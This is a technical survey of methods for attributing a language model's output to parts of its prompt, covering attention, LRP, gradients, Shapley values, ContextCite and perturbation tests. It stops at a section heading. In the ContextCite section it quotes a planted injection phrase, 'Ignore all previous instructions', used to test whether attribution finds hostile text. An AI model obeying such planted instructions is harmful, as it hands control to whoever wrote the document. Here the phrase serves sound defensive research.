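Attention weights come almost free with the model's normal computation. To process a position, an attention block computes a query vector *q* for it, and a key *k* and a value *v* for every position it can draw on. It compares the query with each key to get the weights, and then mixes the values in those proportions:

λᵢ = softmaxᵢ(q · kᵢ / √d)

output = Σᵢ λᵢ vᵢ

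Here *d* is the dimension of the query and key vectors. Each layer runs this computation several times in parallel, in units called heads. A raw attention map shows the weight λᵢ that the last position gives each earlier token, typically in the last layer and averaged over heads. Computing it requires one forward pass and no gradients.

Raw attention weights can't be used to explain why a model wrote one token instead of another. The model computes them before the logits, so the attention map is the same whichever next token a developer asks about. In the carnival problem from Tenney and colleagues, the map would be the same for "9" and "8" at the first digit of the answer.

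Attention weights also don't reflect the length of the value vectors they multiply. A token with a weight of 0.5 and a value vector of length 0.1 adds a vector of length 0.05 to the output, while one with a weight of 0.1 and a value vector of length 2 adds a vector of length 0.2. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) therefore follows earlier research in multiplying each weight by the length of the transformed value vector.

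And by the last layer, a position no longer stands only for its own token. Earlier layers have mixed in information from the text before it, so a high weight on a full stop may really reflect the sentence it ends. Attention rollout tries to trace the weights back to the original tokens by multiplying the attention matrices of successive layers:

Ã⁽ˡ⁾ = A⁽ˡ⁾ · Ã⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾

A⁽ˡ⁾ contains the attention weights between all pairs of positions in layer *l*, and the calculation starts from the identity matrix, in which each position represents only its own token. If the last position gives "soup" a weight of 0.6 in the second layer, and "soup" gives "onion" a weight of 0.7 in the first, then "onion" receives 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42 along this route. Implementations usually adjust the matrices to account for the residual connection, which carries each position's content past the attention block.

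Rollout still uses only attention weights. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) points out that it leaves out the value vectors and the feed-forward networks. The paper also cites earlier experiments in which transformers did surprisingly well with fixed attention patterns in place of learned ones, which suggests that much of the computation happens outside the attention patterns. Like raw attention, rollout gives the input tokens the same scores whichever next token is being explained.

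### The dispute over attention as explanation

In 2019, researchers argued about whether attention explains anything. Jain and Wallace, in *Attention is not Explanation*, studied mostly recurrent networks with a single attention layer, which predate today's language models. According to Bau Lab's summary, attention weights often did not correlate with gradient-based measures of importance, and the researchers could find very different weights that produced the same prediction. This makes it hard to see how any one set of weights explains the prediction.

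Wiegreffe and Pinter replied later that year with *Attention is not not Explanation*. They objected that Jain and Wallace had altered the attention weights for one input at a time and left the rest of the model unchanged, although a model learns its attention together with its other parameters. When they trained whole models to make similar predictions with different attention, the resulting attention weights were less useful than the original ones as a fixed guide for a simpler model. They also argued that a second possible explanation doesn't make the first one false, and that whether attention counts as an explanation depends on what one expects from an explanation.

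For prompt debugging, the two sides differ less than their papers' titles suggest. Wiegreffe and Pinter did not show that attention weights measure each token's effect on the output, and Achtibat and colleagues cite them to support the view that attention alone is inadequate for understanding a model's full behaviour.

More recent results on language models are mixed. In a deletion test by Huang and Chan on three classification datasets, raw attention from the last layer had the best average score of the methods compared on Mistral-7B, so it can be a useful way to rank tokens. But when Huang and Chan kept the model's attention fixed while altering the input, several methods consistently beat it. They conclude that some words attract attention without having much effect on the output. Few researchers now seem to defend raw weights as a complete explanation, and newer methods tend to combine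 them with other information.

### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the target, for instance a logit of 6, and distributes it backwards through the network. Each unit divides the amount it received, called its relevance, among the units that fed into it, until the relevance reaches the input tokens. In the ideal case, the total stays the same in every layer and the token scores add up to 6. This property is called conservation and, unlike completeness, needs no reference input.

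The rule for a linear layer shares out the relevance in proportion to what each input contributed:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ [ zᵢⱼ / (Σₖ zₖⱼ + ε) ] · Rⱼ

where zᵢⱼ is the contribution of input *i* to output *j* (the input times its weight). If inputs of 4 and −1 add up to 3, and the output has a relevance of 6, the inputs get 8 and −2. The small number ε, which takes the sign of the sum, prevents division by zero, but large contributions that nearly cancel can still produce extreme scores. Contributions of 10 and −9.9 would turn a relevance of 1 into nearly 100 and −99.

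For a function with one input and one output, such as an activation function in a feed-forward network, the rule passes all of the output's relevance to the input. This avoids the problem in the saturation example. If one layer doubles *x* and the next caps the result at 1, a relevance of 1 passes through the cap to *x* unchanged, even though the gradient there is zero.

Attention is harder, because it multiplies two quantities that both depend on the prompt. Ali and colleagues treated the attention weights as constants, so that all the relevance goes to the value vectors. You and colleagues call this variant CP-LRP. AttnLRP, which Achtibat and colleagues introduced, gives half to the weights and half to the values. It then has to send the weights' half back through the softmax, for which it uses the rule

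Rᵢ = xᵢ (R′ᵢ − sᵢ Σⱼ R′ⱼ)

where xᵢ is the number that went into the softmax, sᵢ the weight that came out, and R′ the relevance of the weights. Suppose the inputs are 1 and 0, which give weights of 0.73 and 0.27, and the first weight has a relevance of 1 and the second none. The first input then receives 0.27, the second receives nothing, and 0.73 disappears. Achtibat and colleagues justify this by noting that a softmax produces weights even when all its inputs are zero, so part of its output doesn't come from the inputs at all. As a result, AttnLRP's token scores need not add up to the logit. Tan and colleagues accepted the relaxed conservation when they used it on failed benchmark answers, because they considered AttnLRP more faithful than the alternatives.

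AttnLRP can be implemented as a modified version of gradient times input. Arras and colleagues show that software can run an ordinary backward pass and change the gradient only in certain places. At the cap in the saturation example, the input is 2 and the output is 1, so the software would use the ratio of output to input, 0.5, instead of the true slope of 0. Multiplying this by the 2 from the doubling layer and by x = 1 gives the score of 1 again. Computing the whole map takes one forward and one backward pass.

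LRP code used to be model-specific because someone had to write a rule for each kind of layer. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) describes DynamicLRP, which instead works on the graph of elementary operations that automatic differentiation software records during the forward pass. DynamicLRP adds bookkeeping to each operation and then passes relevance back from the output, handling each operation only after all its relevance has arrived.

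A more basic weakness of LRP is that its scores can depend on how a calculation is written. You and colleagues show this with the product 2 × 3 × 4 = 24. A program that first multiplies 2 by 3 splits the 24 equally between the intermediate result and the 4, so the inputs get 6, 6 and 12. A program that first multiplies 3 by 4 gives them 12, 6 and 6. Both programs compute the same function, and in both, setting any one input to zero lowers the result by 24. They confirmed the effect in small networks with a simplified form of attention that has no softmax. In standard attention, the softmax prevents this particular regrouping, so the example is a reason for caution about the rule but doesn't prove that AttnLRP's maps are wrong.

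They also compared the two LRP variants with leave-one-out, which removes a single token and measures the change in the output. On BERT, an older model that reads text in both directions, the variant that treats attention weights as constants matched leave-one-out better than AttnLRP did, especially in the middle and late layers. In early layers, AttnLRP's rule could be more helpful. AttnLRP also performs better in tests that delete or insert tokens in order of their scores. A developer who plans to delete a single phrase might give more weight to the leave-one-out result, but the models tested were sentiment classifiers, and the pattern may not hold for a large chat model.

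### Grad-ELLM and HETA

Two methods from 2026 combine attention with gradients. Grad-ELLM, from Huang and Chan, starts from the sum that an attention block computes at the last position. For each term in the sum, it asks how much that term would raise the target:

Hᵢ = ReLU( Σ_c w_c λᵢ vᵢ_c )

The index *c* runs over the numbers in the value vector, and w_c is the gradient of the target's logit with respect to the matching number in the block's output. The gradients make the map depend on the target token, unlike raw attention. ReLU sets negative results to zero, so the map leaves out tokens that contribute negatively to the target's logit. The method then combines the scores from several layers.

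Huang and Chan compute λᵢ by rescaling the similarities between query and keys to run from 0 to 1. They don't use the model's attention weights because softmax tends to put nearly all the weight on a few tokens. For similarities of 4, 3 and 0, softmax gives 0.72, 0.27 and 0.01, while rescaling gives 1, 0.75 and 0. Rescaling gives more tokens a noticeable score, but it also moves the score away from what the model computed. In their deletion test, the version that used the model's attention weights did better on Llama and about equally well on Mistral.

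Grad-ELLM also requires choosing how many layers to use, and the best number differed between datasets. For each dataset and model, Huang and Chan tried 1, 4, 8, 16 and 32 layers and kept the number that did best on their faithfulness measures. A developer with one failed prompt has no such results to guide the choice. Another drawback is that the method scores positions in intermediate layers, so it can credit a full stop that only carries information from earlier words.

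HETA, from Pramanik and colleagues, multiplies one score by the sum of two others:

Attrᵢ = Mᵢ (β Sᵢ + γ Iᵢ)

To compute Mᵢ, the method multiplies an attention rollout ending at the target position by the size of the value vectors, then scales the scores to add up to 1 across all tokens. Sᵢ measures curvature, or how quickly the gradient changes as the token's embedding changes. Iᵢ measures how much the model's next-token probabilities change when the method masks token *i*. In most experiments, β and γ were both 0.5.

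A token can matter even where its gradient is zero. The curvature term is meant to capture this influence, but it can miss it too because curvature is also local. In the saturation example, f(x) = min(1, 2x) is flat around x = 1, so its gradient and curvature there are both zero. Pramanik and colleagues illustrate the problem with gradients using log(1 + eᶻ), whose slope and curvature are both about 0.000045 at z = −10. In both examples, only the masking term would reliably detect the influence, because only it makes a large change to the input.

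All three terms are zero or positive, so HETA can't show whether a token supported the output or opposed it. The masking term also responds to any change in the next-token probabilities, even one that doesn't affect the target's probability. This makes HETA less useful than a contrastive score for a developer who wants to know why the model chose one word instead of another.

HETA's reported results should be treated with some caution. Pramanik and colleagues report scores of up to 5.10 on a measure of how well HETA finds the relevant part of a text, but the measure as they define it can't exceed 1. They also report that HETA took 455 seconds to process 1,000 texts of 512 tokens with a model of about 6 billion parameters on an A100, a data-centre graphics processor. Masking every token separately would take 512,000 forward passes, or close to three hours even at the processor's theoretical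 top speed. Either the masking works differently from the description or the reported time excludes some of the computation.

### Attention sinks

The attention sink in Nguyen's experiment was the first token of the text. Xiao and colleagues (2024), who introduced the term, attribute these sinks to the softmax. It makes attention weights add up to 1, so a head must assign weight somewhere even when no token is relevant, and the first token is the one that every later position can attend to.

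Heatmap colours are usually scaled to the highest score. If the sink has 0.8 and two phrases have 0.06 and 0.02, both phrases look nearly blank, although one scores three times as high as the other. Template tokens also lower the other tokens' percentages. Without them, the generated prefix in Nguyen's experiment would have 45% of the attribution instead of 29%.

Attention to the first token distorts attention rollout more than it distorts raw attention. In a model that generates text from left to right, the first token can attend only to itself, so any weight that reaches it during the rollout stays there. If every other position sends half its weight to the first token in each layer, only 12.5% is left for the rest of the prompt after three layers, and current models have dozens of layers.

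A developer can leave the sink out of the map, as Captum's tutorial does, or correct the attention weights before using them in the map. Achtibat and colleagues mention a version of rollout that filters out extreme values. HETA multiplies each weight by the length of the value vector, which helps when the sink's value vector is short.

A high score on a sink can be correct. Xiao and colleagues found that models wrote much worse text once the first few tokens had dropped out of memory, so the output can depend on them. But the developer has nothing to edit there, so a map that correctly scores these tokens highly is still more useful with them left out.

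### Access, memory and time

Huang and Chan timed several methods with Llama 3.1 8B on film reviews, using one graphics processor with 48 GB of memory. The times in the table are per review, and a dash marks a method they did not time.

| Method | What it reads | Passes for one target | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | attention weights in one layer | 1 forward | 0.31 |
| Attention rollout | attention weights in all layers | 1 forward | – |
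| Gradient norm | gradients at the embeddings | 1 forward, 1 backward | 0.63 |
| Gradient times input | embeddings and their gradients | 1 forward, 1 backward | 0.63 |
| Integrated gradients | gradients along a path | 1 forward, 1 backward per step | 6.45 (16 steps) |
| AttnLRP | activations and modified gradients | 1 forward, 1 backward | – |
| Grad-ELLM | queries, keys, values and gradients | 1 forward, 1 backward | 0.32 |
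| HETA | attention, values, curvature and masked outputs | several for each token | – |

The small differences probably reflect the software more than the methods. Grad-ELLM took half as long as gradient norm, though both need a backward pass, and Huang and Chan ran the older methods through the Inseq toolkit. The larger gaps do reflect the methods. Value Zeroing, which blanks out one token at a time, took 45.2 seconds per review.

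Memory often limits these methods more than time does. A backward pass needs intermediate results from every layer, which must be stored or recomputed and which grow with the length of the prompt. Attention rollout needs the weights between all pairs of positions. For a prompt of 12,374 tokens, the average length of the agent tasks that Tan and colleagues studied, that is about 153 million numbers per head and layer, or 0.3 GB at two bytes each. Fast implementations of attention avoid storing these matrices, so a developer who needs them has to use a slower one. Tan and colleagues ran AttnLRP on prompts of this length, but only on models below 8 billion parameters because their computing resources were limited. Huang and Chan fitted a 70-billion-parameter model onto a single 80 GB processor by storing each weight in four bits.

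All of these methods need open weights in practice, so a developer whose product runs on a proprietary model could only compute a map by running the same prompt on an open model. That map would explain the open model's output, but the two models may fail for different reasons.

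## Scores from removing or replacing parts of the prompt

Most perturbation methods work on proprietary models as well as open ones. They measure something close to the effect of the edit a developer is about to make, since deleting a sentence to score it is already a small edit. Their main drawback is that the model has to run many times.

### Leave-one-out deletion

The simplest method, leave-one-out, removes each segment in turn. With *f* as the target, the score of segment *i* is

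Sᵢ = f(x) − f(x without segment i)

The target is usually the log-probability of the original answer, computed with teacher forcing. If it is −4 with the full prompt and −9 without one sentence, that sentence scores 5, and deleting it makes the answer about 148 times less probable. Scoring a prompt with *n* segments takes *n* + 1 evaluations, one for the full prompt and one for each deletion.

No method can beat leave-one-out at finding the one sentence whose removal does most to make the bad answer less likely, because leave-one-out tries every candidate. It works less well when segments overlap in meaning. *XPrompt* (Chang, Cao and colleagues, 2024) gives the example prompt "Write a story about the doctor and his patient". Removing "doctor" changes little, because a story about a patient will probably have a doctor in it. Removing "patient" changes little for the same reason, so "his" could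 get the highest score.

### Two instructions that matter only together

Suppose a customer-service prompt says "Treat every refund question as a complaint" and, further down, "Answer complaints with an apology and nothing else". A customer asks how to get a refund and receives only an apology. Neither instruction would have caused this alone. Let x₁ and x₂ be 1 when the corresponding instruction is in the prompt and 0 when it is not, and let *f* be 1 when the model only apologises. Then

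f = x₁ · x₂

Removing either instruction alone lowers *f* from 1 to 0, so leave-one-out gives each a score of 1. The scores add up to 2, although removing both instructions changes *f* by only 1. Each score correctly measures the effect of deleting one instruction, but a developer can't read the scores as shares of the total effect.

The opposite case is a prompt that contains "Answer with an apology and nothing else" twice. *f* is 1 if either copy is present, so removing one copy changes nothing. Leave-one-out therefore gives both copies a score of 0, and a developer who trusted these scores would look for the cause elsewhere.

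### Shapley values

The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, averages a segment's effect over all the combinations of other segments that might be present:

φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ]

Here *S* runs over every set of segments that leaves out *i*, and |S| is the number of segments in it. The weighted sum is equivalent to adding the segments to an empty prompt in every possible order and averaging what each one contributes when added. The refund example has two orders. In each, the first instruction adds 0 and the second adds 1, so each instruction gets an average of 0.5. The scores add up to 1, the full effect, which is the same completeness property that integrated gradients has.

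With the duplicated instruction, whichever copy is added first contributes 1 and the other contributes 0, so the Shapley values are again 0.5 and 0.5. This split is sensible in both cases, but it doesn't show which repair is needed. Changing either instruction fixes the refund problem, while the duplicated instruction has to be removed from both places. A developer who sees two segments with similar scores can distinguish the cases by deleting each segment alone and then both together, which takes three more evaluations.

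An exact calculation needs the value of *f* for all 2ⁿ combinations of segments, which is 1,024 for ten segments and about 1.1 quadrillion for 50. Tools such as TokenSHAP instead estimate the Shapley values from a random sample of combinations. A developer can also sample random orders for adding the segments. Adding 50 sentences one at a time produces 49 partial prompts, so 100 orders take 4,902 evaluations, including one each for the empty and full prompts.

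*TokenShapley* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) avoids the sampling by computing exact Shapley values for a simpler stand-in for the language model. It stores every token of the supplied documents with a numerical summary of the text just before it. To explain an output token, it finds the stored passages most similar to the text before that token and predicts the next token by a vote among the tokens that followed them. Exact Shapley values are practical to compute for this kind of vote. But a stored token can get a positive score only if it is identical to the output token, so the method is suited to tracing a number or a name to its source, where it improved accuracy by 11 to 23% on two benchmarks. It couldn't give "Reply in French" a positive score for a French word that appears nowhere in the prompt.

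### Surrogate models fitted to random deletions

LIME, a method from 2016, makes many altered copies of an input by deleting or masking random tokens, and records the model's output for each copy. It then fits a simple surrogate model that predicts the output based on which tokens are present. The surrogate's coefficients are the attribution scores.

Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, adapted the idea to text generation. Their method, also called ContextCite, scores the sentences of the documents supplied with a question:

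1. Draw a random list of zeros and ones, *v*, with one entry per sentence, and delete the sentences marked 0. Each sentence has an even chance of staying.
2. Use teacher forcing to get the probability *p* of the original answer, or of one statement in it, with the shortened documents.
3. Convert *p* to log(p / (1 − p)), which can take any value and so suits a linear model better than a probability does.
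4. After enough repetitions, fit a linear model b + w₁v₁ + … + wₙvₙ to the results, and use the weights *w* as scores.

The fit uses LASSO, a form of regression that minimises

average squared error + λ · Σᵢ |wᵢ|

The second term penalises large weights and sets many of them to exactly zero. This makes sense when only a few sentences matter, and it lets the method use fewer deletions than there are sentences. *ContextCite* gives an example about the weather in Antarctica with 98 sentences, where it uses 32 random deletions and leave-one-out would need 98. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) applied the same method to single tokens, with λ set to 0.01.

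Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite on Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, using question answering and news summaries. They removed the one, three or five highest-scoring sentences and measured how far the log-probability of each statement fell. With 32 deletions, ContextCite matched or beat gradient norms, attention, text similarity and leave-one-out. Attention came close on Llama but did poorly on Phi-3. In a separate test, they planted hostile instructions such as "Ignore all previous instructions" in the documents, and ContextCite gave the planted text the highest score more than 95% of the time. This is evidence that ContextCite can locate a cause, but a command that takes over the whole answer is about as strong a cause as a prompt can contain.

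A linear surrogate assumes that effects add up. They nearly did in the Antarctica example, where removing both important sentences had close to the sum of their separate effects. Instructions may behave differently from facts in a document, because one instruction often sets the conditions for another. An ordinary linear model fitted to all four combinations in the refund example gives each instruction a weight of 0.5, with a constant of −0.25. It then predicts 0.75 for the full prompt, where the true value is 1, and 0.25 with one instruction missing, where the true value is 0. Each copy of the duplicated instruction also gets a weight of 0.5.

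The random deletions remove about half the sentences each time, so the scores measure a sentence's average effect in a heavily cut prompt. A developer who plans to change one sentence and keep the rest may find the leave-one-out score more useful.

### Joint search for a responsible set

Chang and colleagues responded to the doctor-and-patient problem by looking for a group of tokens instead of scoring them one at a time. They published the method in 2025 under the name *JoPA*, for joint prompt attribution. It looks for the *k* tokens whose masking makes the original answer *y* least probable:

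maximise p(y | x) − p(y | x with k tokens masked)

Trying every group of tokens is impractical for all but the shortest prompts, since a 200-token prompt has 1.3 million groups of just three tokens. The search starts by masking the *k* tokens with the largest gradients. At each step it swaps one masked token for an unmasked one, favouring tokens with large gradients, and keeps the swap if the answer becomes less probable. The search takes one backward pass, plus one forward pass for each swap it tries.

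When three tokens were masked, the advantage of choosing them jointly rather than scoring them individually varied a lot across models and datasets. On news summaries with LLaMA-2, masking the three tokens that Captum's one-at-a-time deletion ranked highest left the original answer with 91% of its probability on average, barely below the 94% for a random control. Masking the three tokens found by the joint search left it with 60%. On the other five combinations of model and dataset, the joint search was ahead by only 3 to 7 percentage points. Some advantage is expected because the search optimises the same probability that this test measures.

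Chang and colleagues also report that their search took about 15 seconds per prompt, compared with 20 to 30 minutes for Captum. Much of that gap is probably because they ran Captum one answer token at a time for every deletion. Teacher forcing can score a whole answer in a single pass.

A joint search works better for duplicated instructions than for instructions that only matter together. With *k* = 2, the search must remove both copies of a duplicated instruction to have any effect, so it finds both. In the refund example, removing one instruction has the full effect, so the search can fill the second place in the group with any token.

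| Method | Both instructions needed | Either copy is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 1 and 1 | 0 and 0 |
| Shapley values | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Linear surrogate | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Joint search for two segments | finds at least one | finds both |

### Replacing text instead of deleting it

Deleting a word can leave a broken sentence, and the model may react to the damage as well as to the missing information, which also causes problems in tests of faithfulness. ReAGent, a method from 2024, substitutes other plausible words instead. In its basic form, the score is the average drop in the target:

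Sᵢ = average over replacements r of [ f(x) − f(x with r in place of token i) ]

The user sets what share of the tokens to replace in each round and how many rounds to run. ReAGent explains one output token at a time, so explaining a whole answer requires repeating those rounds for every token in it. The scores also depend on the replacements. If "polite" is replaced with "courteous", the answer may stay the same and the word looks unimportant, while "rude" would have produced a large score.

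Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, remove this choice by using every possible replacement, weighted by how well it fits. Their attribution score is

Aᵢ = log [ p(y | x) / Σᵥ B(v) · p(y | x with v in place of token i) ]

The sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and B(v) is the probability that token *v* would stand at position *i*, given the rest of the prompt. A language model only predicts forwards, so they calculate B(v) with Bayes' rule:

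B(v) ∝ p(v | text before i) · p(text after i | text before i, v)

Suppose the prompt asks for a "formal" letter and, given the surrounding text, the probability of the word in that place is 0.6 for "formal", 0.3 for "short" and 0.1 for "love". If the answer's probability is 0.02 with "formal", 0.01 with "short" and almost 0 with "love", its weighted average is 0.012 + 0.003 = 0.015. The score is log(0.02 / 0.015), or about 0.29. A negative score means that the answer would be more likely, on average, with another word in that place.

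The actual token is one of the terms in the sum, so the score Aᵢ can never exceed −log B(xᵢ). If the rest of the prompt makes a word 95% certain, its score can't be higher than about 0.05, however much the answer depends on it. When a prompt states an instruction twice, each copy makes the other's words predictable, so this method too can give both copies scores near zero.

One of the experiments led to a successful edit. Llama-3.2-1B was given a short text headed "Passage" and asked when the Cassini space probe was launched. It gave the right year, 1997, but then rambled about the grammar of the sentence. The model reads "Passage" as two tokens, and the second, "age", had a negative score. One of the tokens the model preferred there was "entence", as in "Sentence". When the heading was changed to "Sentence", the reply began "The answer is 1997." Deletion scores would not have suggested a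 replacement. This is a single case with a very small model, and the new reply still went on to discuss the tense.

Shilpika and colleagues compared their score with five others, including LIME and ReAGent, on seven short prompts and six models with up to 1.7 billion parameters. Their score was usually the best or close to it on four tests of faithfulness. But with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, it needs 100,000 evaluations for each position in the prompt. They suggest limiting the sum to the most probable replacements, but leave this to future work.

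### Re-scoring the old answer or generating a new one

Most of these methods can either re-score the original answer or compare it with a newly generated one.

Re-scoring is precise and quick, but it gives a high score to prompt text that only affects how the answer is worded. *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2025) gives two answers with the same meaning, "Targeted radiation therapy is suggested" and "We suggest targeted radiation therapy". Suppose that removing a sentence from the prompt makes the model switch from the first answer to the second, and the probability of the first falls from 0.6 to 0.1. The sentence then scores log(0.6 / 0.1), or 1.8, although the advice is the same.

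Comparing meanings solves this particular problem. Dong, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *PromptExp*, convert both answers into lists of numbers with a sentence-embedding model and score the masked token as

Sᵢ = 1 − similarity(new answer, original answer)

They also try a cruder version, which is the share of words in the new answer that weren't in the original. For the two radiation sentences, that share is two out of five, so a harmless change still scores 0.4. An embedding-based score should be close to zero. But embeddings can make the opposite mistake by placing "suitable for you" and "not suitable for you" close together, which would hide the problem in the quiche example.

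In a sentiment classification test with GPT-3.5 and Llama-2, Dong and colleagues found that the embedding version was the best of their methods at identifying words whose replacement flipped the answer. The answers were only "POSITIVE" or "NEGATIVE", so the result is weak evidence about long replies. Their log-probability version was also at a disadvantage because GPT-3.5 returned only its most probable tokens at each position. When the original token was not among them, the formula set its log-probability to zero, which is the log-probability of a certain event. The formula therefore treated a token that had become very unlikely as if the model were certain to write it.

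New answers also add noise if the model samples its output, and a single comparison can't separate the effect of the deletion from luck.

### Separating real dependence from chance

Rauba and colleagues treat this as a statistical test. The developer samples *k* answers to the original prompt and *k* to the altered one, then measures the similarity of many pairs, some with both answers from the original prompt and some with one answer from each. The first kind shows how much answers vary when the prompt is unchanged. The effect size, *T*, measures the difference between the two sets of similarities, and so how far the altered prompt has moved the answers beyond that variation.

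To see whether *T* could be due to chance, the developer puts all 2*k* answers in one pile, splits them at random into two new groups and calculates *T* again. If the change to the prompt made no difference, the original grouping should be nothing special. After *B* random splits, of which *c* gave a value at least as large as the real one, the p-value is

p = (1 + c) / (1 + B)

With 999 splits, 11 of which match or exceed the real *T*, the p-value is 0.012. Reshuffling reuses the same answers, so it needs no more calls to the model.

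The test works for any change to the prompt. In *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models*, also from 2025, Rauba and colleagues use the same approach to build a salience map. They replace each token with several tokens whose embeddings are closest to its own, and average the effects. In one example, the answers to a request for legal advice depended noticeably on the person's name, which should have been irrelevant.

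A map involves many tests. If a developer tests 50 sentences that have no effect, an average of two or three will still have p-values below the usual threshold of 0.05. The simplest correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.001. Five answers per prompt are then too few, because ten answers can be split into two groups of five in only 252 ways, so the p-value cannot get much below 0.004. Seven answers per prompt allow 3,432 splits, which is enough in principle, but detecting small effects takes far more answers.

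A high p-value doesn't show that a sentence is irrelevant. In a clinical example, none of the five highest-ranked words had a significant effect. Rauba and colleagues took this as confirmation that the model was stable, but too few samples could give the same result. In their other 2025 paper, they more carefully note that a nonsignificant result means only that the chosen similarity measure detected no shift.

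Similarity also reflects changes unrelated to the failure, so a developer who knows what went wrong can measure the failure directly instead, for example by checking whether each answer consists only of an apology. The developer can then use the same shuffling to test whether removing an instruction changes how often the failure occurs.

### Closed models and the cost of a map

Perturbation is the main option for developers who access a model through an API, which lets their software send prompts and receive answers. The version they can use depends on how much information the API returns.

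Re-scoring requires an API that accepts a fixed answer and returns the log-probability of each token in it. Many APIs return log-probabilities only for text the model has just generated, and often only for the few most probable tokens at each position. That is enough if the answer is a single label such as "urgent", but not for re-scoring a paragraph. Shilpika and colleagues describe log-probabilities as easy to obtain when a model runs locally, in contrast to a vendor's API, and *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* assumes that a closed model returns only text. Access can differ between models from the same provider, so a developer should check the exact model's documentation before choosing a method.

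When a model returns only text, leave-one-out, surrogates and sampled Shapley values still work on newly generated answers. Monteiro Paes and colleagues extended LIME and SHAP (a family of methods based on Shapley values) to this setting. ContextCite and the probabilistic score, as designed, need log-probabilities, and JoPA also needs a gradient. A search could start from random tokens instead, but Chang and colleagues found that their search did worse without the gradient to guide it.

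Using an open model as a substitute for a closed one looks risky. Rauba and colleagues ranked the words of a prompt by their influence on seven models, and the correlations between the models' rankings ranged from −0.07 (GPT-4 and Llama-3-8B) to 0.44. Even GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 had a correlation of only 0.14. Sampling noise probably accounts for some of the disagreement, since it can scramble the order of words that have hardly any effect, which lowers the correlation even between similar models. But the results give no reason to expect that a ranking from Llama would explain a failure in GPT-4.

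The energy-based approach trains a substitute on the closed model's outputs. The substitute learns to distinguish real prompt-response pairs from mismatched ones. The approach then trains a second, small network to pick out the prompt sentences that best match a chosen part of the response. After training, the method produces a map without calling the API. But it learns which sentences tend to go together, and a sentence can match the response closely without having caused it. The paper describes the result as observational, not causal.

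For a prompt of 50 sentences with 25 tokens each, one map takes the following number of evaluations, each of which re-scores one answer or generates a new one.

| Method | Evaluations | For 50 sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | one per sentence, plus one | 51 |
| ContextCite | chosen by the user | 32 to 256 in the published tests |
| Exact Shapley values | 2ⁿ | about 1.1 quadrillion |
| Shapley values from 100 random orders | 100 · (n − 1) + 2 | 4,902 |
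| ReAGent | rounds × output tokens | 2,000 with 10 rounds and 200 output tokens |
| JoPA | one gradient, then one per swap | chosen by the user |
| Probabilistic score | prompt tokens × vocabulary | 125 million with 100,000 tokens in the vocabulary |

Suppose each answer has 200 tokens, and the API charges $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. Leave-one-out then costs about 23 cents with one new answer per deletion, or $2.27 with ten answers for each version of the prompt to deal with sampling noise. Shapley values from 100 random orders cost about $16 with single answers and $159 with ten. If the model also writes 2,000 tokens of reasoning before each answer, leave-one-out with ten answers costs about $12.50. Scoring single tokens instead of sentences would take 25 times as many deletions. For much longer inputs, methods such as TracLLM reduce the number of calls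 by narrowing the search.

These amounts are small for a company that fixes one important prompt, but large for a tool that recomputes the scores after every edit. A developer can save most of the cost by first generating one answer for the full prompt and one for each deletion, then 20 new answers for the full prompt and for each of the five most suspicious deletions. That takes 171 answers instead of the 1,020 needed to give every version 20. The second round needs new answers because some sentences will have looked suspicious in the first round by chance. This shortcut still misses duplicated instructions, which show no effect until the developer removes both copies.

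## Long prompts and long outputs

A 50-sentence prompt is short by current standards. Retrieved documents, a meeting transcript or an agent's action history can bring a prompt to thousands of tokens, and the agent failures that Tan and colleagues studied averaged more than 12,000. A single sentence may still cause the failure, but every other token also gets a score, and thousands of tiny scores can add up to more than that sentence's score. Removing one segment at a time also becomes slow. Reasoning models have a similar problem in their output, because they may write thousands of tokens before the answer, and those tokens can receive most of the attribution.

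### A secret message in irrelevant text

To see how attribution methods cope with long prompts, Zhang, Wang and colleagues, in *The Fragile Truth of Saliency*, adapted the needle-in-a-haystack test, which researchers normally use to check whether a model can find a fact in a long text. They hid a sentence giving "Yin" as the password to the zone of Hagazin among essays on unrelated subjects, and ended the prompt by asking for the password. Once the model had answered correctly, they computed a salience map for "Yin" and measured its hit ratio:

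hit ratio = score of the system prompt, secret message and question / total score

The essays have nothing to do with the password, so a perfect map would have a hit ratio of 100%. The table gives some of the results, in per cent. AT2, from *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, learns how much weight to give each attention head. AtMan weakens the attention to a token and measures the effect, and TDD converts the model's internal states into predictions about the next token. Attention bias optimization (ABO) is Zhang and colleagues' own method.

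| Method | LLaMA-2-7B, 1,000 tokens | LLaMA-2-7B, 4,000 tokens | Mistral-7B, 1,000 tokens | Mistral-7B, 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal score for every token | 7.5 | 1.9 | 7.2 | 0.7 |
| Gradient norm | 11.5 | 2.3 | 10.2 | 1.2 |
| Gradient times input | 12.2 | 1.7 | 13.6 | 1.8 |
| TDD | 15.6 | 3.4 | 13.3 | 4.4 |
| TokenSHAP | 17.7 | 5.2 | 15.5 | 3.7 |
| AtMan | 19.9 | 4.3 | 20.2 | 3.1 |
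| AT2 | 21.2 | 6.6 | 20.4 | 5.6 |
| ABO | 41.8 | 18.8 | 45.3 | 15.4 |

Zhang and colleagues report that at 10,000 tokens, existing methods put over 90% of the score on the wrong tokens, with a range of 94% to 99% in their results for Mistral. They also describe several methods as close to random beyond 2,000 tokens, but even at 4,000 tokens, only the two gradient methods in their table clearly are. The other four still have about two to four times the hit ratio that equal scores would give. A seventh existing method, attention rollout, appears in their chart for LLaMA-2 but not in the table.

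### What the hit ratio measures

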